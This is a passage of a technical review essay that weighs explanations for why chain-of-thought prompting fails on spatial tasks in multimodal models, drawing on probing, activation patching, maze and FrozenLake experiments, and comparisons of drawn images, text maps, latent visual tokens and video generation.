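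The gap between the columns is good evidence for the deflationary view. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the original harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out each game afresh on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. The result also fits the view that chains of thought fail because they lack a spatial state, since the settings restored a record the harness had been discarding.

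None of these scores compares CoT with direct answering. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* compares the same model at different reasoning levels and in different harnesses. The closest condition to direct answering is GPT-6 Astra with reasoning effort set to "none". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, the model scored 96.7% at that setting and 98.6% at the maximum. On the standard harness, it scored 35.2% and 62.7%. But GPT-6 Astra wrote notes as it played, such as `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which records the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. Writing such notes is reasoning in text, whatever the effort setting.

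Oddly, the "low" setting scored 17.5% on the standard harness, half the score of "none". ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but perhaps at "none" the model puts its working into the notes, which the harness keeps, and at "low" it puts some into hidden reasoning, which the harness discards.

The scores do show that the best models of late 2026 can read a text grid, track positions in it and plan moves, largely by writing things down. Weaker models still can't. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. Training aimed at this kind of puzzle may account for part of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* names targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes of Opus 5's jump, and reports that independent tests suggest narrower gains. The scores also come from abstract grids, whereas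 Kancheti and colleagues found most of their losses on photographs. The newest models in their comparison date from 2025.

### Losses without reasoning training

The strongest objection to the view that training and prompts are at fault is that CoT also lowers scores in models that never had reinforcement learning for reasoning. On MindCube, a plain CoT prompt lowered the score of LLaVA-OneVision-72B, released in 2024, from 48.6% to 37.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an ordinary chat model, fell from 78.0% to 67.5% on V*Bench, a test of fine detail in images. The early drop on VSI-Bench was in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also answers without long reasoning. GRPO can't have caused these drops.

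A defender of this view can say that ordinary models also learned step-by-step writing from data full of mathematics. In their survey, Liu and colleagues make the related point that CoT can organise what a model knows but can't supply spatial knowledge it never learned. But if any failure can be attributed to missing training, the view becomes impossible to refute. Training the same model on the same spatial data, with and without written reasoning, would test it.

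*SpatialLadder* (2025) compared versions of a model trained with and without written reasoning in a staged programme of spatial training. The version without it stopped improving early, while the version with it kept improving and finished with higher accuracy. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) is less encouraging. It trained models on several styles of chain, including one that writes out a map, with about 100,000 examples of each, and tested them on relative direction in VSI-Bench. It reports a typical gain from CoT of around 2%, well below the gain from adding more good spatial data, and found that long spatial chains tended to contradict themselves.

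Written steps can lower accuracy even when the models being compared trained on the same problems. This was also true of the copies of Anole-7B, which did worse on FrozenLake with written steps.

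## Whether models represent space internally

The five explanations disagree about where spatial information is lost. A model may represent the layout in its activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) but lose it when it writes sentences. In that case the problem is the medium, and a drawing might preserve information that sentences leave out. If the layout was never in the activations, changing the format can't recover it. The model would have to work it out step by step, as it does when it searches an adjacency list, or get it from a tool.

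### Reading a layout off the activations

At every layer, a transformer has a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity off that vector. For a coordinate $y$, a linear probe takes the vector $h$ and computes

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on examples where they know the true coordinate, then test the probe on new ones. The usual score is

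$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1. One that does only as well as always guessing the average $\bar{y}$ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the true coordinates typically lie 3.6 units from their average, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.40 still misses by about 2.8 units.

A high probe score shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. If the prompt contains "the agent is at (3,1)", a probe can recover the 3 and the 1 from any network that keeps a copy of its input. A low score is also ambiguous, because the activations may contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

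To test whether a model uses spatial information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see how the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "move left" and "move right". They copy the activations at one layer from the second run into the first and let the first run finish. If the answer shifts towards the second prompt's answer, the answer depends on something in those activations. Researchers can also add a direction to the activations, such as the difference between the average activations for "left" and for "right", or set chosen units to zero. Any large disturbance can change an answer, so careful researchers compare each edit with a random one of the same size.

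### Positions, headings and coordinate programs

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, applied these methods to text problems of three kinds. In the first, the model reads relations such as "D is behind C" and works out where one item is relative to another. In the second, it starts facing north, follows a list of turns and gives its final heading. In the third, it starts at (0,0,0), carries out moves, reflections, rotations and scalings, and gives the final coordinates. An and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B in English, Chinese and Arabic, probing every layer. The models had to answer with a single letter, without any written reasoning. These are the English results for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, with 200 questions per task and a 25% chance of guessing correctly:

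| Task | Accuracy | Best $R^2$ | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 49% | 0.37 | 19 |
| Heading | 28% | about 0 | – |
| Coordinate program | 62% | 0.40 | 20 |

(The paper's text gives the last $R^2$ as about 0.25, but its table gives 0.40.) The probes did best in the middle layers and much worse in the last layers. An and colleagues conclude that models build partial spatial representations that are lost before the answer, and that they don't represent heading at all.

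The position result is weaker evidence of a layout than it looks. Each sentence places a new item one unit from an earlier one, and the probe has to predict how far the last item is from the first. Suppose a probe ignored which items the sentences connect and only counted "left" against "right", "above" against "below" and "front" against "behind". With 3 to 10 sentences per problem and the earlier item chosen at random, an average of about 2.8 out of 6.5 sentences lie on the path between the two items. The others add noise to the count. Such a probe would score

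$$R^2 \approx \frac{2.8}{6.5} \approx 0.42$$

which is slightly better than any position probe in the study. Counting words doesn't help with heading, because turns wrap around and two lefts give the same result as two rights. The contrast between position and heading could therefore come from the arithmetic of the tasks, without the model having a map in either case.

The patching results are better evidence. An and colleagues reversed one operation in a coordinate program and copied the resulting activations into the original run. This moved the output towards the altered program's answer, most strongly at layers 14 to 18. They also removed the most influential spatial features, and report that accuracy fell by 14.5% on the programs and 29% on the heading task. The second drop is hard to interpret because accuracy on that task was already close to chance.

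They found that many of the failures on coordinate programs were purely arithmetic, and take this to mean that success partly reflects skill with numbers. The failures alone don't establish that, because a model that got only the sums wrong had presumably followed the spatial operations correctly.

Two other results raise doubts about the data. Llama scored 0% to 4% on four-option questions, far below chance, though its probes did as well as Qwen's. Its replies were probably unusable. The table also lists layer 31 as the best layer for the Qwen base model, which has only 28 layers. An and colleagues suggest that writing out steps would steady these representations by storing intermediate results, but they didn't test CoT.

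### Networks trained on mazes, and a general model on a grid

In earlier work, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied two transformers of about 19 million parameters each, trained only on mazes written as adjacency lists. The models solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In each list, a semicolon followed every pair of connected cells. At the semicolon, some first-layer attention heads attended to both cells, which left a record of the connection there for later layers to use.

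Spies and colleagues found these records with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few active features. Switching on the feature for a passage missing from the maze could make the network plan a route through that passage, so the network was using the record. Adding passages worked better than removing them. In one network, adding a passage worked only 35% of the time and removing one never did, partly because that network couldn't handle lists longer than those it had trained on. Earlier researchers had found maze passages with linear probes but had struggled to change the route by editing what the probes found.

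These networks stored the list of connections given in their input. Each cell had its own token, so they did not have to infer from a drawing which squares touch. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports two outcomes for models trained on paths through grids. In one, the late layers held a coordinate system that a linear probe could recover. In the other, the model had no coordinates and grouped cells by the moves they allowed, which may be enough to navigate without a map.

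Training also affects how well such networks navigate. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict several steps ahead and back instead of only the next token. These transformers did considerably better than same-sized ones trained the usual way, and beat larger ones that had also learned from written A* searches.

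In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) tested whether general language models represent a grid the same way in every format. An agent on an empty 5×5 grid had to reach a goal one move at a time, with positions given as coordinates, as a drawn grid or in prose. Llama-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66% of trials with JSON coordinates but in only 30% with a grid of symbols.

Linear probes could recover the positions of the agent and goal at every layer and in every format, but a probe trained on one format usually failed on another. Probes worked best around layer 5 for coordinates and around layer 10 for drawn grids, as one would expect if the model can copy positions from coordinates but has to work them out from a drawing.

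Martorell also found 286 units that tracked whether a move was correct in all six versions of the prompt. Setting them to zero lowered the success rate only from 59% to 55%. Removing every unit that tracked correct moves in the JSON format meant removing 59.7% of the total, and the model stopped producing coherent actions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model needs a spatial representation, but it does suggest that the part shared by all formats is small and that the model can do without it. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, also found that linear probes could read object positions in text-only models, and report from interventions that the models use them.

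### What multimodal models get from a picture

The broadest recent test is by Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialProbe*. They showed 18 open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, computer-generated scenes of objects on a table with a robot arm. The questions asked where an object is, which way it faces, or whether two blocks fit together. Yang, Yin and colleagues trained probes at four points between the image and the answer. On this scale, 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

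| Property | Probe | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 84 to 94 | 51 |
| Orientation | 49 to 58 | 15 |
| Whether shapes fit | 19 to 20 near the image, 4 to 5 near the answer | 0 |

The models represented much more information about position and orientation than their answers reflected, but the probe found little information about shape at any point. On questions about which cube was above another, the models were right 90.0% of the time when the correct cube also appeared higher in the picture and 34.8% of the time when it didn't. The probe's accuracy stayed above 80% in both cases.

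The researchers then described a change in words and checked whether the activations changed to match. To rule out effects of the description alone, they compared each case with one where the same change happened to a different object. By the time the model reached the answer, a described movement had updated the object's position in 27.6% more scenes than in the comparison. For a described rotation, the figure was 4.7%. Rotation mostly marked the object as changed, and the mark was almost identical to the one left by a movement that didn't affect the answer. Even when the question stated the starting orientation, the models answered as if every rotation were a half turn. This agrees with An and colleagues' heading result, and here word counts can't explain it.

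Yang, Yin and colleagues also gave the models robot tasks that needed the same skills. The best open model succeeded on 22.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25.0% and GPT-6 Astra on 54.2%. Outside researchers can't probe the two closed models, so nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra does better because it represents rotation or because it solves the tasks another way.

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, found that probes can make a model look more capable than it is. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, with the photograph and then with a grey image. These are percentages, and guessing gives 50:

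| Direction | Probe | Answers with photograph | Answers with grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| Front or back | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The model used the photograph properly only for left and right. Its answers about above and below didn't depend on the photograph, although the probe did best there. Strengthening the vertical direction in the activations raised accuracy by 21 points with the photograph and 19 points with the grey image, so the gain is little evidence that the model recovered hidden knowledge. On front and back, the photograph made the model worse than chance. The pattern was similar in nearly all of the 14 models tested.

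Liao and colleagues conclude that the vertical probe was detecting a habit of answering "above". A constant habit can't fully explain the probe's 94% score, because it doesn't distinguish questions whose answer is "below" from the rest. The probe must be using something that differs between questions, which could be the object names, since lamps tend to be above tables, or the photograph itself. Probing the model with the grey image as input would show which. The front-back reversal may be specific to one benchmark, because the same model judged depth correctly on two others. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model learned a different convention for the camera's viewpoint.

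Spatial information seems to originate in the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into tokens. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, traced most of it there and found it spread over background tokens as well as object tokens. Amplifying it across the whole image corrected errors. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) traced left and right in Qwen2.5-VL to the encoder's code for position. Models can also lose spatial information as they process it. In the caption-matching models of *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a probe read a spatial relation almost perfectly from the relation word, but the token that summarises the whole caption kept less information about the relation than a plain list of the caption's words would.

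### Where attention falls

One common explanation for spatial errors is that the model looks at the wrong part of the picture. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, tested this explanation on cases where adding an option led the model to a wrong answer. For example, a model might correctly choose "left" over "right", then choose "behind" whenever it was added as a third option. They collected 55 cases from seven open models in which accuracy was perfect with two options and fell by at least 80 percentage points with three.

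The models' attention maps barely differed between right and wrong answers (average correlation 0.978), and in the two cases that Ma and colleagues show in detail, attention stayed on the two objects. When the model had answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true relation 99.8% of the time, but only 13.7% of the time when a blank image replaced the picture. So in these cases the probe relied on information from the image, and the right answer was available to the model.

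The words caused the errors. Adding a spatial word lowered accuracy by 97.8 points, while adding an irrelevant one such as "violin" lowered it by 16.7. Ma and colleagues then trained only the language part of each model, on pictures of a single pair of shapes. Accuracy on the three-option cases rose from 2.2% to 91.7%, and accuracy on public benchmarks also improved. These results are selected extremes on simple scenes, so they don't rule out attention as the problem in other cases. Attention on the objects is also an incomplete measure if the background carries spatial information, as Cui and colleagues found.

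### What a step-by-step prompt changes

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, come closest to testing CoT itself. They asked ten open models which quarter of an image an object was in. They added the difference between the average activations for two quarters to the model's activations at the word for the object, then checked whether its preferred option changed. With a prompt asking for only the letter, the edit changed some answers in all ten models. With "Let's think step by step", it had almost no effect in eight of them. A prompt that asked the model to describe where it saw the object restored the effect in all ten.

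This looks as if CoT cuts the model off from what it has represented, but Wang and Xu measured the preference among A, B, C and D immediately after the prompt, when a model told to reason first isn't about to give a letter. When they repeated the edit in three models at the point where the model gave its answer, it did push the model towards the target option. In full replies under CoT, steering towards the wrong quarter still lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in the three models that handled the prompt well. The same suppression appeared for colour in all ten models, so it isn't specific to space.

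### What each explanation should expect

If chain-of-thought fails because words are a poor medium for spatial reasoning, a model's activations should contain more spatial information than its answers do. For position and orientation, they contain far more. But in nearly all these experiments the model answered without writing any reasoning, so written reasoning can't have caused the loss. The results of Ma and colleagues offer some support for the explanation, since words such as "behind" pulled models away from the right answer, though a little training fixed that. For rotation and shape fit, the activations contain little information, so a model that draws instead of writing would have little to copy from them.

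The view that chains of thought keep no spatial state fits the rotation results well. Models should need a written record most where they fail to update an internal one, and both An and colleagues and Yang, Yin and colleagues found that models fail to do this for turns. Neither study tested whether writing "now facing east" after every turn would fix the problem, but it probably would, because the task is easy to do in words.

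If lost grounding explains the failures, a model should represent the spatial relation at first and stop using it as the text grows. Wang and Xu provide partial evidence of this. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B ignored the photograph on vertical questions even when it wrote no chain of thought, which counts against lost grounding as a general explanation.

The symbolic view fits the evidence better. If it is right, models should use coordinates and lists easily and need extra work to use drawings. Martorell's results match this in both accuracy and depth of processing. The maze-trained networks also fit, since they stored the list.

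If training is at fault, models should often already have the spatial information, and modest training should make it usable. Ma and colleagues found this for simple relations. But the probes found almost no information about shape fit, so training would have to teach the models to perceive it.

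## Drawn images against text maps as intermediate steps

The explanations also differ on what form the intermediate steps should take. If text itself is the limit, a model that draws its intermediate steps should beat one that writes them, even when the written steps include a correct map. If chains of thought fail because they keep no spatial state, a drawing and a text map should help about equally. Many studies compare pictures with text, but few include a correct map in the text.

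### Problems that come with their drawings

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning*, built a benchmark called MIRA from 546 problems that people tend to solve by sketching. In one type, a die rolls across a board and the model has to add up the numbers that land face down. Each problem comes with one or more correct intermediate images. Models received the question and picture alone, then with an instruction to reason in text, and then with that instruction and the intermediate images. These are the average scores of 15 closed models, in percent:

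| Category | Direct | Text-only CoT | CoT with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 12.1 | 12.4 | 15.7 |
| Physics | 20.6 | 20.7 | 40.0 |
| Spatial and logical puzzles | 9.5 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| Cause and effect | 15.1 | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| All problems | 13.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |

Across all the models, including the open ones, the images raised scores only from about 12% to 16%, an average relative gain of 33.7%. Physics scores nearly doubled, while scores on the spatial and logical puzzles rose by one point.

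Text-only CoT made no difference on average. Zhou and colleagues point to relative losses of 18.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.0% for o3, but those losses amount to about 17 and 13 questions out of 546, and either could be due to chance.

The gains from images are hard to interpret because the images contain part of the solution. One geometry problem shows two sets of points and asks how many red dots lie where their outlines overlap. GPT-5 got lost when it described the outlines in words. It correctly counted four dots when it received a picture with both outlines already drawn, but drawing them was most of the work of solving the problem. The same objection applies to the experiment in which GPT-4o received drawings from a model trained on the task, and to the tests that gave models a correct map of a room.

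Zhou and colleagues tried to match the images in text by writing instructions for each type of problem that followed the same steps. These instructions added 1.4 points for the closed models, an average that weights the four categories equally. With the same weighting, the images add about 6.5 points over text-only CoT, so the gap is wider than the overall scores suggest. They conclude that some steps need visual information that text can't fully capture. But an instruction to outline the points and find the overlap only tells the model what to do, while the picture shows the result. The matching text would be a list of the outlines' corners, which the experiment didn't test.

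### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test has to give the model the same information in the drawn image and the text map. If a picture of a maze shows the current cell, the walls and the route so far, the text map needs to include all three. Pictures can also leak clues in less obvious ways. A picture of the maze after the third correct move reveals that move, and a fixed number of pictures reveals the length of the route.

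The two models also need to start from the same base model and train on the same number of solved examples, each in its own format. Even then, text may have an advantage if the base model was trained on far more prose than diagrams.

A generated image usually takes hundreds of tokens, while a line of coordinates takes a few dozen. With the tokens needed for one image, a model reasoning in text could record ten positions or try a second route. Comparisons between models that draw and models that write should therefore give both the same total number of tokens.

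Finally, the model should produce the intermediate steps itself, so that its drawing errors count in the comparison. Supplying correct pictures is still useful to test whether a model can read them, as long as the text condition also gets a correct map.

### Correct pictures against correct text

*MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) came close to that last comparison with five puzzles designed to be hard to put into words. In one, based on the game Rush Hour, the player moves cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a car park. The cars stand at odd angles and fit no grid, which stops a model from writing the puzzle out as a text map.

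Models did badly from the picture. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, performed about as well as people who had between 5 and 10 seconds. Zeller and colleagues then described the same puzzles in text, with the size of the car park, the exit, and each car's centre, dimensions, angle and direction of travel. A person would find this much harder than looking, because it means calculating which cars would collide. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well with the text as people did with the picture. (The people were five doctoral students, two of whom were authors of the study.)

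They also gave versions of Gemini that can generate images a correct picture of every step. On a puzzle about fitting shapes into an outline, both versions did much better than their text-only counterparts. On two folding puzzles they only matched those counterparts, and on Rush Hour and a sliding puzzle they still didn't reliably beat chance. For Rush Hour, a correct text description of the starting position helped more than correct pictures of the steps, the opposite of what one would expect if text were what held the models back. The comparison is imperfect because the image-generating models aren't identical to the text-only ones, and because the text contained exact measurements that a model would otherwise have to estimate from the picture.

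Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, compared two kinds of correct picture with text-only CoT on six puzzles. One kind was a new picture after each move. The other was a single copy of the starting picture with gridlines and coordinates drawn over it. These are the scores on the 30 medium and 50 hard mazes:

| Model | Text-only CoT | Picture after each move | Grid drawn over the maze |
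|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83 / 74 | 27 / 0 | 77 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 / 24 | 23 / 0 | 93 / 82 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 43 / 28 | 63 / 20 | 93 / 92 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 100 / 98 |

GPT-5.4 fell from 74% to 0% on hard mazes when it received a correct picture after every move, even though each picture showed the exact spatial state. The test procedure probably explains much of the drop. The model had to commit to one move at a time, and the attempt ended if it made an invalid move or took more moves than the shortest route. In a written chain of thought, a model can follow a dead end and back out before it answers.

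The grid greatly helped three of the four models. It adds no new information about the maze, but it labels the cells, which makes the maze much easier to write down. So the grid, the most useful drawing in the study, may have worked by helping models put the maze into text. Zhu and colleagues did not include a condition with a written map, which would have tested this directly.

### One model trained on words, coordinates and drawn lines

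Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most controlled comparison in *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which before training solved fewer than 10% of 4×4 mazes from pictures, to reason in different formats. One copy described its route in compass directions. Another gave the coordinates of each cell it passed through. A third also gave coordinates, but software then drew a line through them on the maze and returned the new picture to the model.

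Each copy was trained on 8,000 worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning on a further 20,000 mazes for up to 1,000 steps. The training mazes ranged from 4×4 to 6×6, and the test mazes were 7×7.

The copy that drew lines learned fastest, in roughly half the reinforcement-learning steps that the compass copy needed. But all three eventually solved 100% of the training mazes, and drawing gave no higher accuracy at the end. The drawn lines were always accurate, because software placed them, and they carried the same information as the coordinates. If text had been holding the other copies back, this is where drawing should have pulled ahead. (A score of 100% on small mazes leaves no room for a difference, so the result on larger mazes matters more.)

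Du and colleagues then trained a copy that wrote only the list of cells on its route. It learned faster than the drawing copy and also reached 100%. They compared the two copies on larger mazes in two tests. In the first, the copies trained only on 6×6 mazes and were tested on 7×7 ones. In the second, they saw worked solutions up to 6×6, practised on mazes from 7×7 to 9×9, and were tested on 10×10 ones. The copy that listed cells generalised better both times, and the drawing copy stopped improving after about 800 steps.

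This fits the idea that a model needs a record of its position and that the medium matters little. A list of cells is about the shortest such record. But the formats differed in more than their medium. The drawing copy's chains were much longer, and the coordinate chains included some wrong turns with corrections.

On photographs, "drawing" meant cropping the picture and looking again. The model scored about the same on V*Bench either way, 83.3% with cropping and 85.9% without it, a difference of five questions.

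### A written position after every move

Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, looked at which written record works best. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find a safe route across FrozenLake maps. All the copies trained on the same 1,000 small maps, from 3×3 to 6×6. In the results below, each copy received the map as a list of coordinates, and only the written steps differed:

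| Steps | Small maps | Maps from 7×7 to 10×10 | The same, with a distant goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 60 | 7 |
| A narration of each choice | 91 | 59 | 9 |
| Updated coordinates after each move | 93 | 88 | 75 |
| Coordinates and narration | 95 | 92 | 83 |
| A full record of an A* search | 98 | 89 | 74 |

A "distant" goal is at least six rows or columns from the start, farther than in any training map. Narration alone hardly helped the model reach these goals. Writing down the player's new position after every move raised accuracy from 9% to 75%, and adding narration raised it to 83%. This is strong evidence that an ordinary verbal chain lacks a spatial state and that plain text can hold one. The format of the map still mattered, as the model scored 41% on distant goals when Neuhaus and colleagues used character grids for both the input and the steps, with narration.

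Text maps also led to lower scores on larger maps whose routes needed more directions of travel. Most routes on the original maps need only one or two. On larger maps where the shortest route needs three, the copy that wrote coordinates and narration fell from 92% to 22%, and with four directions it scored 2%. The copy that wrote out an A* search scored 48% with three directions and 17% with four. Training it on another 1,000 maps with four-direction routes raised its four-direction score to 55%.

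Neuhaus and colleagues also list their scores beside published results for models that draw, including 86% for Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought. The comparison isn't like for like, because the drawing model had to predict where a given list of moves would end, while Neuhaus and colleagues' models had to find the moves. The drawing models also started from pictures, while the text models received exact coordinates. When Neuhaus and colleagues gave their model a picture and trained it to narrate, it scored 80% on small maps and 3% on the distant goals. They didn't train a model that reads a picture and then writes coordinates after each move, which would have been the right comparison for a model that draws.

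### Pictures that models draw for themselves

Unified models can both read and generate images, so they can draw their own intermediate steps. Zhu and colleagues tested nine or more of them, and the most capable was Google's Nano Banana 2. On 120 easy versions of the six puzzles, it solved 22.5% with text-only CoT, 45% when it first drew a grid over the picture and then reasoned in text, and 15% when it drew a new picture after every move.

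Some earlier gains from drawing every move came from a leak. The usual procedure had the model draw exactly as many pictures as there were moves in the shortest solution, which revealed how many moves it needed. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), one of the evaluations that Zhu and colleagues followed, requires one image per move. Some models kept much of their accuracy even when random noise replaced the pictures. Zhu and colleagues removed the leak by having the model estimate how many steps remained. On a parking puzzle, accuracy then fell to 0% for two models, from 56.6% for the open model Show-o2 and from 40% for LLaDA2.0-Uni.

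A plausible but wrong picture can lower a model's accuracy more than random noise does. On easy mazes, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 70% with text alone, 60% with random noise in place of a gridded picture, and 15% with a picture of a different maze. It scored 83% with a grid drawn by Nano Banana 2 and 100% with a correct grid.

Models may also draw a picture and then not use it. Zeller and colleagues extracted the moves shown in generated pictures of Rush Hour and compared them with the moves the same model proposed in text. Even on the easiest level, about half of the puzzles a model solved were solved only in pictures or only in text. To fix this, *How and What to Imagine?* (2026) proposes hiding parts of the original views during training, so the model can recover the missing evidence only from the picture it has generated.

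Bigverdi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, trained a unified model called BAGEL on questions about things that the input doesn't show directly. To count the chairs in a room from several photographs, for example, the model learned to generate a view of the room from above. Training on these pictures often worked better than training on written chains of thought, which in some cases lowered accuracy substantially. On counting, the pictures added 3.4%. If that means percentage points, the gain is about nine questions in a test of 260 and could be due to chance.

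The gains often remained when the model drew nothing at test time. In those cases, the pictures must have helped by improving what the model learned, not by serving as a scratchpad. The same thing happened when researchers trained Qwen3-30B to draw text maps, so the effect isn't specific to images. A closer control for the counting task would be to train a copy of BAGEL on the same overhead view, written as a list of chairs and their positions. *SpatialImaginer* (2026), which trains a model to choose between words and pictures for each question, raises the same issue. It contrasts its approach with text-only reasoning that loses track of the geometry between views, but a written map might also fix that problem.

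### Hidden visual tokens

A model can also reason with images without turning them into pixels. Between stretches of text, it produces internal vectors that represent an image and reads them back as input. Mirage, one such method, trains the model to match these vectors to pictures of the correct route.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether the content of those pictures matters. They retrained Mirage on FrozenLake with the correct pictures and got 76%, the same as the original result. When they shuffled the pictures, so that each map came with a picture of another map, they got 77%. Their own model, trained on the answers alone, got 78%. On this task the hidden pictures seem to have contributed nothing. Zeller and colleagues trained a larger model with Mirage on Rush Hour. It beat the untrained frontier models on puzzles of two and three moves, but most of that advantage came from the training,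 since a copy trained on text alone did nearly as well.

Another method, LatentUM, writes each move and then produces hidden tokens for the resulting map. It scored 99% on small FrozenLake maps, 27% on larger ones and 4% on larger ones with a distant goal. The copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that wrote coordinates and narration scored 95%, 92% and 83%. LatentUM had to read the map from a picture, which weakens Neuhaus and colleagues' claim that this is a win for text. Their own picture-reading model, which narrated its moves in words, dropped similarly, from 80% to 29% to 3%. The drop seems to come from reading larger pictures, regardless of the kind of intermediate step.

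The best result for hidden tokens comes from *Scaffolding Minds* (2026), which trains them to improve the accuracy of the final answer without requiring them to imitate a picture. On FrozenLake, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 23.0 points and the best earlier hidden-token method by 9.5. The earlier methods were trained on the same helper pictures, so extra information can't explain the second gap. But neither baseline writes down its position after each move, the simple step that raised accuracy so much for Neuhaus and colleagues.

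### Solving mazes by generating video

A video model can solve a maze by generating a clip in which a ball rolls from start to goal. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning via Video*, trained a video model and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same mazes and compared the routes they produced. These are the percentages of routes that exactly matched the shortest one:

| Maze type | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video model |
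|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 12.5 | 33.3 |
| Curved paths | 29.2 | 56.9 |
| Field of traps | 22.2 | 38.9 |
| Three-dimensional | 31.9 | 65.3 |
| Sokoban | 29.8 | 4.2 |

The video model did better on four of the five types but much worse on Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target and must plan where to stand for each push. It reached the goal in 69.4% of the Sokoban clips, but that measure depends only on where the moving object ends up. Some of the models tested produced clips in which the ball passed through walls or vanished and reappeared.

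This is the best evidence here for a visual medium, and both models had the same training data. But Wan and colleagues don't describe training the language model to keep a text map, so it could have done worse because it lacked a spatial state as easily as because it used words. They drew the curved mazes so that coordinates would be no help. If using text were what held the language model back, the video model's lead should be largest on those mazes. The lead there was 28 points, compared with 33 on the three-dimensional mazes and 21 on the regular grid, and with around 70 mazes of each type those leads are too close to rank.

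Video also has trouble with long routes. According to *Video Models Reason Early* (2026), video models settle on a route early in generation, and their success rate drops sharply once the route reaches 12 steps. To solve longer mazes, they have to generate several clips, each starting from the last frame of the one before. Without training on the task, Google's Veo 3.1 never beat chance on Rush Hour. Each attempt cost $3.20, more than 60,000 times as much as a text-only answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did about as well.
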